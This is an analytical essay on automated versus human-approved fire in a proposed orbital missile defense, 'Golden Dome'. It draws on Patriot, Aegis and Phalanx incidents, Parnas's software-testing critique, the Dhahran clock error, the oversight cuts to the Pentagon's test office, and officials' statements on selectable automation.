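A Defense Science Board review found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software and run the system largely automatically, which made sense against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, though, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the batteries faced only nine missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly. An orbital defense would have a similar problem in peacetime, when nearly every rocket it detected would be harmless.

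The two shootdowns also went wrong in different ways. In the first, people approved the shot, but almost all their information came from the computer. ARI calls this kind of uncritical trust automation bias and warns that it gets worse as decision time shrinks. The Patriot crew had about a minute, twice the 30 seconds considered in boost-phase studies. In the second, the officer misunderstood what the system would do. A defense that became more automatic as a crisis grew would give officers more chances to make that mistake.

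### Phalanx and Aegis

When its crew has put it in automatic mode, the Phalanx gun finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose crew had left its Phalanx in standby, where it could not fire. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. The gun might have missed even in automatic mode.

The opposite mistake happened in February 1991, when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radars, and the Phalanx on a nearby frigate automatically fired at the chaff. Several rounds struck the *Missouri* but injured nobody. Phalanx is easier to supervise than an orbital interceptor because its range is only a mile or two and the crew can see what is around the ship. Commanders can also leave it off until they expect an attack.

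Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, comes closer to what an orbital defense would need. Its crews write conditions called doctrine statements, which can cover a target's speed, altitude, heading and distance. Depending on the mode, the system may recommend a shot or fire at anything that meets the conditions. The crew can tailor the statements to a mission, test them beforehand, and prevent all firing with a physical switch.

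In the worst mistake involving the Aegis combat system, a human decided to fire. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Several people reported that it was descending toward the ship, although Aegis data showed it climbing. The captain ordered the shot less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

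Supporters of automation can fairly point out that a rule requiring the target to be descending would have prevented the attack. The Navy's investigators found that the equipment had worked and that stress had led the crew to misread it. However, Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner either, so a rule based only on distance and heading could have produced the same result. The captain also had longer to decide than a Hwasong-18's entire burn, so a few more seconds would help only if they brought new information that the officer could use.

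### For and against pre-delegation

The best argument for pre-delegation is that people make better decisions when they aren't under attack. Officials can spend months on a firing rule, test it against records of past launches, and correct it after each rehearsal. If the rule turns out to be wrong, investigators can find out who approved it and why. A watch officer with 20 seconds to decide has no time to test or correct his decision, and he may freeze or, like the crew of the *Vincennes*, mistake something harmless for the attack he expects.

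Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but couldn't establish their purpose, and nobody there had the authority to act. They complain that the government has so far bought interceptors, satellites and launches, but has not contracted for the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon or for a test of that rule. They want the government to establish and rehearse such rules before it fields the first interceptor.

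The main objection is that people also write bad rules when they are calm. The classification criteria behind the Tornado shootdown were written in advance, and they failed because the designers hadn't allowed for an ordinary aircraft flying home the way the Tornado did. Air-defense crews can at least practice against real aircraft every day, while the people writing an orbital firing rule would have no real attacks to learn from.

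Software can also repeat a mistake much faster than people can correct it. An officer who misjudges one rocket may be more careful with the next, but a faulty rule would apply to every interceptor in the constellation at once. Ten rockets carrying satellites, or a burst of sensor errors, could trigger ten shots within seconds. Designers could let the software fire only one or two shots before a person had to approve more, but that would weaken the defense against a real salvo.

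The arguments for pre-delegation support giving the authority to an officer more strongly than giving it to software. A watch officer could follow a rule that senior officials had written and rehearsed, while still checking for something they hadn't foreseen, such as a space launch announced an hour earlier. This would satisfy the strict reading of section 224. Letting the software fire alone would save perhaps ten seconds, which would reduce the number of interceptors needed against a single Hwasong-18 by about 400. Keeping the officer can justify those extra interceptors only if the officer has information that the software lacks, because an officer who sees only the computer's conclusion can do little except agree with it.

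## Whether the engagement software can be tested

An officer who approves each shot still depends on software to track the missile, choose an interceptor and guide it. An engagement lasts about two minutes, so nobody could repair a software fault during one. In the 1980s, computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust such software before its first battle.

### Parnas's argument

David Parnas explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) why he had resigned that June from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran Reagan's program. The panel was studying battle-management software, which decides which weapon fires at which target. Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to defense work in general.

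Testing a few cases reveals less about software than about most machinery. A bridge that carries slightly more weight sags slightly more, so an engineer can test a few loads and predict the rest. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next, because one changed digit may make it run different code. Testing every input is hopeless even for simple programs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) cites an estimate that checking every addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one per second, would take 1.3 billion years.

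Most programs become reliable through use, as people run into faults and programmers fix them. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam, and programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter. He argued that a missile defense could never go through this process:

1. Programmers have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys. The enemy keeps those details secret and can change some of them on the day of battle.
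2. The software runs on a network that the enemy is attacking, so nobody knows which satellites and links will still work. Parnas had seen programs cope with failures only when the failures were rare, unrelated and familiar, and when the system had spare capacity and no strict deadlines.
3. Nobody can stage a realistic test.
4. The battle is too short for people to find and correct errors.
5. Even if the software would in fact work, nobody could be confident of that beforehand.

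Parnas wrote that he couldn't build the missile defense system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he didn't expect another 20 years of research to change that.

The argument is strongest against Reagan's original goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which would have required near-certainty. A defense that only has to make a small attack look risky could be worth having even if it might fail. But the operators of a limited defense would need just as much confidence that it won't fire at a harmless rocket, because it would monitor launches every day.

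John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, replied in notes titled *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science makes even the most complex programs impossible to verify. That is true, but verification compares a program with a description of what it should do, and Parnas thought nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one.

### The Eastport panel's answer

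The rest of the panel finished its work without him. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) conceded that the software would contain errors and that "short of a war, there can never be a full-scale test". It still concluded that the software was feasible if engineers designed the whole defense around it. The panel complained that contractors instead chose sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra that would cost less than 5 percent of the total.

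The panel preferred a loosely coordinated defense. Satellites near one another would form a battle group, which would track missiles and choose targets from its own data. It would send only a summary to headquarters. Commanders would still control permission to fire. If the groups didn't depend on one another, engineers could test one and infer how the others would perform.

Planners already reasoned this way about American nuclear missiles. Nobody has fired them all at once, but if one type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of the missiles of that type to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't usually cause another's.

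Loose coordination wastes some shots, because two satellites may fire at the same missile while another gets through. The panel's preliminary simulations suggested that the defense would need about 20 percent more shots than with perfect coordination. The panel considered this a good tradeoff for simpler software. Against ten Hwasong-18s, with automatic firing, 20 percent would add about 3,200 interceptors to the American Physical Society's estimate of 16,000.

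The penalty could be larger for Golden Dome. The Eastport panel assumed that each satellite would carry several weapons with a range of about 2,000 km, while the society's interceptors can reach only about 400 km against a Hwasong-18. The society's constellation also has no spares. If ten interceptors each chose one of ten missiles at random, an average of 3.5 missiles would have no interceptor aimed at them. Neighboring satellites could avoid most of this by exchanging short messages about which target each will attack, and engineers could still test those neighbors together as one unit.

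A more serious problem is that software copies don't fail independently. A programming error is present in every copy, whereas a cracked valve in one missile may reveal little about the next. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that replacing a failed program with a copy of itself produces the same failure under the same conditions. Testing one battle group thoroughly therefore reveals a lot about how the others would perform in the tested conditions, but they might all fail together in untested ones.

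The panel hoped to reduce this risk by having different companies write software for different groups. That should help, though probably less than one might expect. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people each wrote their own program to decide whether to launch an interceptor. In a million simulated tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, apparently because some cases were hard for everyone.

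The Eastport approach works best against a single missile, which involves only a few satellites. When a salvo comes from one area, the satellite groups overhead at that moment must handle all of it, and groups elsewhere can't reduce their workload. The Eastport panel warned that complex systems can seem perfect when lightly loaded and then fail under heavier loads, as delays and faults combine in unexpected ways.

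### The 1988 finding

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the dispute. The office's advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group. The office concluded that there was a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the defense would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance.

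The office based this judgment mainly on experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and correction, in an environment its engineers understood well. The United States had written software for defenses that intercept warheads near the end of their flight, but never for a boost-phase defense. Engineers had tested even the earlier Safeguard system against only one or two missiles at a time.

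SDIO replied that it could manage the software problems and test adequately. It pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defense without testing either one completely. But a defense against a salvo of ICBMs would lack the advantages of both systems. Minuteman missiles fly independently once launched, and Aegis crews can practice against real aircraft and correct faults between voyages.

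The Heritage Foundation also rejected the office's finding, in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*. But people inside the program saw the same difficulty as the office. *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* found gaps between the testing the program needed and the technology it expected to have. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, Donald Latham, the Pentagon's senior official for command and communications, said that "a one-on-one test is going to be meaningless" and asked how anyone could test many interceptors against many missiles.

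The office didn't estimate the probability of failure, and nobody built the system, so the finding remains an informed judgment. The office also warned that backup software can introduce its own faults. The space shuttle carried four computers running the same program and a fifth running a different one as a backup. On an early launch attempt, the fifth couldn't synchronize with the others, and NASA postponed the flight.

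### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired, because its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the software kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it converted the count to seconds, but its 24-bit arithmetic couldn't represent a tenth exactly. Each conversion therefore gave a time slightly too short, and the error grew with the count:

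clock error ≈ 0.00000095 × seconds since the last restart

The radar checked only a small region around the predicted position, and the error moved that region away from the missile:

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the search region |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.07 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.34 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the region. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

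A test lasting a few hours could easily have missed the fault. The Army had designed Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe, where it would move around and run for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft.

The Army learned of the problem on February 11, two weeks before the attack, when Israeli crews reported the shift after eight hours of operation. Army officials assumed that other crews didn't run their batteries that long, but they released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Until it arrived, crews could have corrected the shift by restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds.

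The failure at Dhahran supports Parnas's claim that software becomes reliable by being used and corrected. The Israelis found the fault because they had attached data recorders, which American commanders avoided because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Engineers then had a correction ready in five days. But they needed repeated Scud attacks to learn from, and an orbital defense might face only one attack.

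An interceptor satellite would run for four or five years, so a slowly growing error would have much longer to become dangerous. The Patriot's timing error would reach about 150 seconds after five years without a restart. Satellites normally correct their clocks, so this exact fault is unlikely, but others could build up in the same way. Operators could send a correction by radio instead of by cargo plane. They would probably update a few satellites at a time to avoid a gap in coverage, so neighboring interceptors would run different versions for a while.

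### What Golden Dome has tested so far

DefenseScoop reported on Golden Dome's first two large tests, one of which took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the tests checked the software and sensor-to-weapon links over the longest ranges the military had tried. Companies without Golden Dome contracts could watch. Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the next year and said he wanted to learn where the system fails.

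These tests are useful because many failures happen where one contractor's equipment connects to another's. But the United States isn't known to have flown an interceptor prototype in orbit, so the tests probably used other weapons or simulated interceptors. Gibson didn't describe any tests with a salvo, jamming or lost satellites.

Golden Dome has followed some of the Eastport panel's advice. Guetlein made command and control an early priority, and nine companies now guide its development. Gibson says the design is based on "disaggregation", which suggests separate parts that can work without a single center.

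However, 12 other companies are designing interceptors, and others are building the tracking and relay satellites. Parnas warned about software that has to combine many parts when each part's maker can change it separately. Gopalaswamy and Dant share part of this concern. They want the government to specify the decision software as a separate component with open interfaces, and to hire a neutral company to make everyone's equipment work together. They worry that a single supplier would become a point of failure and gain leverage over the government.

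### What tests can establish

Engineers can test individual parts of an orbital defense fairly well, but no peacetime test can reproduce a large attack:

| What has to work | How to test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor | Fire it at a real missile | How it handles an unfamiliar missile or a last-second swerve |
| One communications link | Break or jam it on purpose | What an enemy would do to many links at once |
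| Recognition of harmless launches | Run the software on every real launch with the weapons disabled | Rare kinds of launches |
| Assignment of interceptors in a salvo | Simulate millions of attacks, some using real satellites | Whether the simulations resemble the enemy's plan |
| The whole defense under attack | No realistic test exists | Whether several kinds of failure would combine |

The interceptor tests planned for the next few years belong in the first row. One success against a missile in flight would show that the design can work, but not how often. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an interceptor hits at least 90 percent of the time would take 29 hits in a row. At $22 million per satellite, those 29 tests would cost about $640 million plus the targets, which is affordable for a constellation costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

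The critics of the 1980s largely overlooked that space launches provide a free way to test the software. With its weapons disabled, the system could monitor every real launch and record whether it would have fired. At about 300 launches a year, ten years without a mistake would give 95 percent confidence that it fires wrongly at no more than one rocket in 1,000. It would take 90,000 launches, or 300 years, to demonstrate a rate of one in 30,000, which is about one wrongful shot per century. Strictly speaking, the count would also restart after any significant change to the software.

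Simulations can cover far more cases. If an attacker disables five of the 30 satellites near a launch site, there are 142,506 possible combinations of missing satellites, and a computer can try them all against many different salvos. The Eastport panel also proposed sending simulated data to real satellites in orbit, so that their own computers would respond as if an attack were under way. But simulations can only include behavior that somebody thought to program, and programmers would lack the data needed to simulate a new decoy that a country had developed in secret.

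These methods could give reasonable confidence in a defense against one familiar missile. Parnas's objection still holds for a defense against ten missiles accompanied by countermeasures, jamming and attacks on the satellites. Faster computers can simulate many more battles than in 1985, but testers still don't know what the enemy will do.

### Learned software and machine-checked proofs

Parnas also discussed artificial intelligence, which in the 1980s often meant collecting rules of thumb from experts and adding another rule whenever the program met a case it couldn't handle. He distrusted these programs because "one never knows when the program will fail".

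A similar objection applies to machine-learning programs, which instead find patterns in examples. Engineers can measure how well a trained program identifies recorded launches, but they may be unable to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar plume. The problem is worse if an enemy is trying to fool the program. The Office of Technology Assessment listed an opponent's knowledge of a weapon's algorithms as a security concern, because the opponent could then devise ways around them. With a stolen copy of a learned program, an attacker could try thousands of simulated plumes and flight paths until the program classified one as a space launch. The attacker would still have to build a missile that behaved that way, which is much harder than changing a digital picture.

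Mathematical proof offers stronger assurance than testing because it can cover every possible input. Parnas's 1985 dismissal of it is out of date. He found a convincing proof of even a small part of the defense software "inconceivable", but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core of nearly 9,000 lines. AI can now write code and help construct such proofs, which reduces the labor.

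However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Frederick Brooks, a software engineer quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, considered writing a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of building software. AI could help find contradictions in the specification, but it can't discover an enemy's secret tactics by checking code.

Some requirements for an orbital defense are easy to specify and don't depend on what the enemy does. Engineers could try to prove that the software never fires outside an authorized area, never fires after its permission expires, and always stops steering the kill vehicle when a valid cancel order arrives. The proofs would still assume that the computer and clock work properly, which is harder to guarantee after radiation damage.

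A rule to fire at every ICBM and never at a satellite launcher is much harder to specify in terms software can use. No proof can make the program distinguish a Minotaur IV carrying a satellite from an MX missile when the data look the same. Machine-checked code therefore weakens Parnas's case about programming errors but not his point about specification. It could be very useful for enforcing limits that people set in advance, but much less useful for deciding whether an attack is under way.

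### Independent oversight after the 2025 cuts

Because so much depends on simulations, someone has to check that they are realistic. The Eastport panel recommended building several simulators and having at least one independent party check each component. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, does much of the independent review of major American weapons and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

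Bertrand's *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* reports that the office circulated a memo in late April 2025 placing Golden Dome on its oversight list. On May 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff and ended its contractor support. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) cites several sources who said that concern about the office's plans for Golden Dome was part of the reason. Hegseth told senators that "the concerns were not specific to Golden Dome", according to Global Defence Technology's *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. In his order, he described the work he was eliminating as redundant and not required by law, and promised savings of $300 million a year.

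GAO audited the results in June 2026. The office had gone from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented problems.

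Published counts of the oversight list differ, but all of them show that the office dropped 90 to 94 programs. Two Democratic lawmakers said that some of these could become part of Golden Dome, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). These accounts don't make clear whether Golden Dome itself is still on the list.

The orbital interceptors could also receive less scrutiny because they are prototypes. A letter from lawmakers released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites GAO's concern that the services may be using rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing requirements. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track route were on the test office's list. The lawmakers complained that by July 31 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from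 its website.

Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. "No testers, no failures," he told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. His prediction is probably too strong, since the program and the military services still run their own tests, but the people running those tests also have a schedule to meet. A small independent team with access to the classified simulations could check the assumptions about enemy missiles, lost satellites and decoys before the Pentagon buys thousands of interceptors.

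## Official claims of human control set against the timelines

Officials say operators will be able to turn Golden Dome's automation up or down. Gen. Guetlein, the program's director, told a missile defense symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, on August 11, 2026, that he wanted to let "the warfighter" choose how much to use, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). He expected operators to choose more automation as events in a battle began to move "faster than human speed".

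On September 14, at the Air and Space Forces Association's conference, he said that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as a threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation".

The two remarks are consistent. Both describe what the system will be able to do, and neither commits anyone to using it in a particular way. They also apply to all of Golden Dome, which includes ships and ground batteries as well as any interceptors in orbit.

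### What contractors and other officials have said

Some contractors were blunter a year earlier. At the August 2025 symposium in Huntsville, Dan Wald, Booz Allen Hamilton's director of artificial intelligence, described moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Software would recommend intercepts, and the crew could shrink from a dozen people to two. His description leaves the human's role unclear, because if the software only recommends a shot, somebody still has to approve it and is therefore in the loop.

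Patrick Biltgen, also of Booz Allen, said, "The human is the weak point in the loop." He thought some situations might require a "full auto mode", provided it had undergone proper verification and validation. His remarks come from a SpaceNews article that Space4Peace (2025) reposted.

Booz Allen is developing an interceptor, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, doesn't appear to share that interest, since she argued that physics rules out a practical boost-phase defense from orbit. But she too thinks the timelines require Golden Dome's command and control to be fully autonomous, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025).

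Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has made the most explicit official case for automatic fire. In a podcast in early March 2026, he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because the defense is "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported the remarks. His argument is reasonable for a hypersonic glider that has been flying toward the United States for many minutes, but much weaker for a rocket 45 seconds after launch, when the defense may not know whether it threatens anyone.

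Michael also told Pirate Wires (2026) that it would be impractical to put people in space to see, target and shoot a missile in 90 seconds. But an officer on the ground can send an order to an interceptor in about a second, so the obstacle is the time people need to judge the launch. His views matter because the holder of his post takes part in the Pentagon's first senior review of an autonomous weapon.

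He was explaining why the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that today's systems "are simply not reliable enough". Michael said the company had been willing to make an exception for the missile scenario, but the two sides give different accounts of the talks.

Guetlein said less about human control when he testified to Congress. On April 27, 2026, he told a Senate subcommittee that the program would network existing weapons, automate them and use artificial intelligence to get "a better fire control solution" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He didn't say who would authorize a shot, and none of the three senators at the open hearing asked him. They may have asked in private,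 since the chair, Deb Fischer, mentioned classified conversations about the program.

Senator Jacky Rosen asked Guetlein how the defense would cope with Chinese jamming, and he replied that some of its parts could "operate independently, at the tactical edge, if necessary". He didn't say whether that included interceptors in orbit. If it did, an interceptor that had lost contact could fire only with permission given beforehand, even if the rest of the system required human approval.

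### The best case for selectable automation

Guetlein's plan makes good sense for most of Golden Dome. A subsonic cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 km, and an ICBM's warhead coasts through space for 20 minutes or more, so officers can approve each shot individually when there are only a few. In a raid by hundreds of missiles and drones, they would probably need more help from software, which a selectable system would allow. Aegis and Patriot crews already choose between more and less automatic modes.

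Guetlein said that Golden Dome uses artificial intelligence primarily to combine data from many kinds of sensors, which could help an officer decide by producing a clearer picture sooner. The Army also planned to start cautiously with its own part of the system. It would first define what people do at each terminal in a fire control center, then work out what data a machine would need to do the same, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025).

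Other layers also reduce the pressure to fire early. Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told the senators that several layers would give more chances to engage, so an officer who doubted a warning could wait for a better track. Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors aren't guaranteed as DOD weighs cost* (2026) reported that Guetlein has said he won't put orbital interceptors into production if they cost too much, so the hardest case may never arise.

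Supporters also argue that a defense would give leaders more time. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, promised that it would "expand decision space". In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, one speaker imagined China firing a single missile at the United States to test American resolve before invading Taiwan, and argued that a defense would give leaders time to react adequately.

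That argument is about the president's decision on how to respond to an attack. If the interceptors stop the missile, no American city has been destroyed, so the president is under less pressure to retaliate at once and could have hours to think. A watch officer or a program still has to decide within seconds whether to fire the interceptors.

### Four meanings of human control

An official who promises human control could mean any of four arrangements. They leave a person very different amounts of time when a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 rises without warning:

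| Form of control | When the person acts | Time to act after a surprise launch |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | Before the interceptor fires | None if the constellation needs automatic firing, 30 s if it is more than twice as large |
| Vetoing a shot | During a countdown or the interceptor's flight | Up to 110 s if the interceptor can accept a cancel order in flight |
| Switching the system's mode | As a crisis grows | None, because the launch is the first warning |
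| Writing the rules | Months or years earlier | None, because the work is already done |

"100% human-in-the-loop" normally means that a person **approves each shot**. In peacetime this requires an officer who is at the screen at all times and already has permission to fire. The CSIS speaker said that ten years of frequent missile attacks around the world had made American warning crews very practiced at detecting and tracking launches. The crews have had much less practice at deciding within seconds whether to shoot at a missile.

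An on-the-loop arrangement, in which an officer can veto a shot, doesn't necessarily save time over one in which the officer must approve it. If the software waits ten seconds for a veto before firing, the interceptor loses as much reach as if the officer had taken ten seconds to approve. The veto saves time only if the countdown is very short or the officer can still call off the interceptor in flight.

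A veto in flight works best against a mistake involving one rocket. By the end of the 110 seconds, the officer would have watched the rocket for about two minutes and could see, for example, that it was heading due east toward orbit. The veto works less well in a salvo, because each officer has less time for each rocket. If ten rockets rose together and Wald's crew of two divided them equally, each person would have an average of 22 seconds per rocket.

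The officer also needs something to judge besides the computer's conclusion. ARI warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. Another writer in The Space Review (2026) argues that the Pentagon should specify what military decision software must be able to show about its reasoning, and cites Golden Dome as a pressing example. For a rising rocket, the display might show the launch site, the heading and whether anyone had announced a launch. An officer could check these much faster than a raw track.

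Switching the system to automatic, as Guetlein described in September, suits a crisis that builds over days. It can't help against the first missile of a surprise attack, because an officer with time to see the launch and switch modes would also have time to approve the shot. It could help against later missiles, but an attacker trying to overwhelm the defense would fire them all at once.

Humans can control the system by **writing the rules** for when it fires. This works however little time there is to decide, but nobody judges the particular rocket that is rising. Every automatic weapon is under human control in this sense, so the promise of human control would hold even with Guetlein's setting at "fully automated". Section 224 of the 1987 defense act, if still in force, seems to require more than written rules for a boost-phase defense.

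### A setting that depends on what the Pentagon buys

Operators could switch the software from automatic fire to human approval in an instant, but they couldn't add satellites to make up for the delay. Suppose the Pentagon bought 16,000 interceptors, enough to engage ten Hwasong-18s with automatic firing by the American Physical Society's estimate. The same constellation could engage fewer missiles as the officer took longer to decide:

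| Decision time | Hwasong-18s (solid fuel) | Hwasong-15s (liquid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 40 |
| 10 s | 8 | 36 |
| 20 s | 6 | 32 |
| 30 s | 4 | 29 |
| 60 s | 1 | 19 |

These figures are 16,000 divided by the number of interceptors needed per missile, rounded down. They are based on the society's other assumptions, including that interceptors never fail.

Operators could realistically choose human approval over automatic fire against liquid-fuel missiles, because the defense keeps most of its capacity even with 30 seconds for a decision. The same delay removes more than half of its capacity against solid-fuel missiles. A minimal constellation of 1,600 interceptors can engage only one Hwasong-18 when set to fire automatically, and its coverage would have gaps whenever operators switched it to human approval.

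A supporter could answer that a peacetime attack would probably be small. Being able to engage four missiles may be enough for an accidental launch or a single shot meant to test American resolve, and in a war operators could switch to automatic fire and engage all ten. This argument is good for a large constellation but weaker for the 7,800 interceptors in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, which by the same arithmetic could engage only two Hwasong-18s if an officer took 30 seconds to decide.

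Golden Dome is preparing first for decapitation and rogue-state attacks, which are also likely to come as a surprise, while the peacetime setting is in force. The Arms Control Association reported that this first stage will rely on existing weapons, so the claims of human control would conflict with the timelines only if the Pentagon later assigned the same job to orbital interceptors.

An orbital layer would be of little use against a decapitation attack from a submarine near the coast, even with automatic firing. An interceptor could reach about 140 km if launched automatically, and about 30 km if an officer took 30 seconds to approve the shot.

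The Pentagon would leave commanders more choice by sizing the constellation for human approval than for automatic firing. A constellation of 36,000 interceptors could engage ten Hwasong-18s with 30 seconds of decision time and 22 if it fired automatically, so commanders could use either setting. With a constellation sized for automatic firing, they could keep a person in the loop only by accepting less protection.

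The competition for the interceptors may favor the smaller constellation. Guetlein said that once the companies have passed all four tests, the Pentagon will ask of the interceptors, "is it affordable? is it scalable?" A company that assumes automatic firing can promise to stop a Hwasong-18 with fewer than half as many interceptors as one that allows 30 seconds for a decision. Unless the Pentagon tells every company to assume the same decision time, the cheapest bid may be the one that leaves no time for an officer to decide whether to fire.

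The Pentagon could prevent this fairly easily. In July the Space Force chose the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University as an independent adviser, to keep the companies' designs consistent with the wider system. The laboratory could ask each company how many missiles its constellation would stop with 0, 10 and 30 seconds of decision time. The fourth test, in which an interceptor has to work as part of the whole defense, could include an officer who must approve the shot. Some of these choices may already be settled. Guetlein told the Senate in April that the entire architecture had been approved, though the decision time it assumes isn't public.

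### Who moves the setting

Gopalaswamy and Dant make the sharpest criticism of Guetlein's description, although they call Golden Dome "the right program" and welcome its fast schedule. They accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows, and that a large attack would leave "no time for a human decision on each shot". But they object that Guetlein has described "a slider without deciding who moves it", and they ask which engagements the system would then take on by itself and which it would refuse. They point out that governments settled similar questions about nuclear weapons through doctrine and law, and that such questions can't be settled by software.

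Guetlein's "warfighter" could be anyone from a captain to a four-star general. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) describes Northern Command's new Joint Task Force Gold as the operational arm for Golden Dome's defenses, so its commander is one candidate. But Space Command also has an interest. Its leader, Gen. Stephen Whiting, wants the new capabilities to "nest right into our overall command-and-control system", according to Aerospace America. If one command operates the satellites and another defends the homeland, both need to know whose order changes the mode.

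If only the president may turn on automatic fire, an attack that kills the president could also keep the system in its slowest mode. Letting a watch officer turn it on means a single misreading could put thousands of interceptors under automatic control. The Pentagon could divide the authority by letting the watch officer approve individual shots and reserving the automatic mode for someone more senior.

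A 1973 alert gives an idea of how long a deliberate change takes. On the night of October 24, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent a letter threatening to intervene in the Arab-Israeli war. Senior American officials met at the White House without President Nixon and raised the worldwide alert level about an hour later. An hour is quick for a political crisis but much longer than the boost phase of a Hwasong-18 missile, which lasts less than three minutes.

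The evidence for moving the setting may also be weak. Preparations to fuel a large liquid-fuel missile can give some warning, but a solid-fuel missile leaves the factory already fueled. Guetlein acknowledged in a written statement to the Senate that North Korea's new solid-fuel missiles "can be launched with reduced warning". Commanders would have to rely more on intercepted messages, troop movements and the other government's statements, all of which can also appear in a crisis that ends peacefully.

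Gopalaswamy and Dant ask what happens when an adversary learns what moves the slider. An adversary planning a real attack could avoid the usual signs of a crisis so that the system stayed in peacetime mode. One wanting to embarrass the United States could create those signs and then launch a satellite, hoping the interceptors would destroy it. Keeping this information secret makes both harder, but it also keeps other countries from knowing when an unannounced space launch might be shot down.

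Reducing the automation could be harder than increasing it, because a commander would have to explain restoring human approval if an attack came the next day, but might never have to explain leaving the system on automatic for another week. A rule could require the automatic mode to expire after a day unless a named official renewed it, so that someone would have to justify keeping it on.

### What physics establishes about automation

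If a defense takes 30 seconds to identify a rocket, Lamb's timeline leaves the interceptor only 45 to 75 seconds to reach it. People can dispute the details, but politics doesn't change a missile's burn time or an interceptor's acceleration. The American Physical Society bases its estimates of constellation size on such figures and on assumptions about the interceptors and the area they defend.

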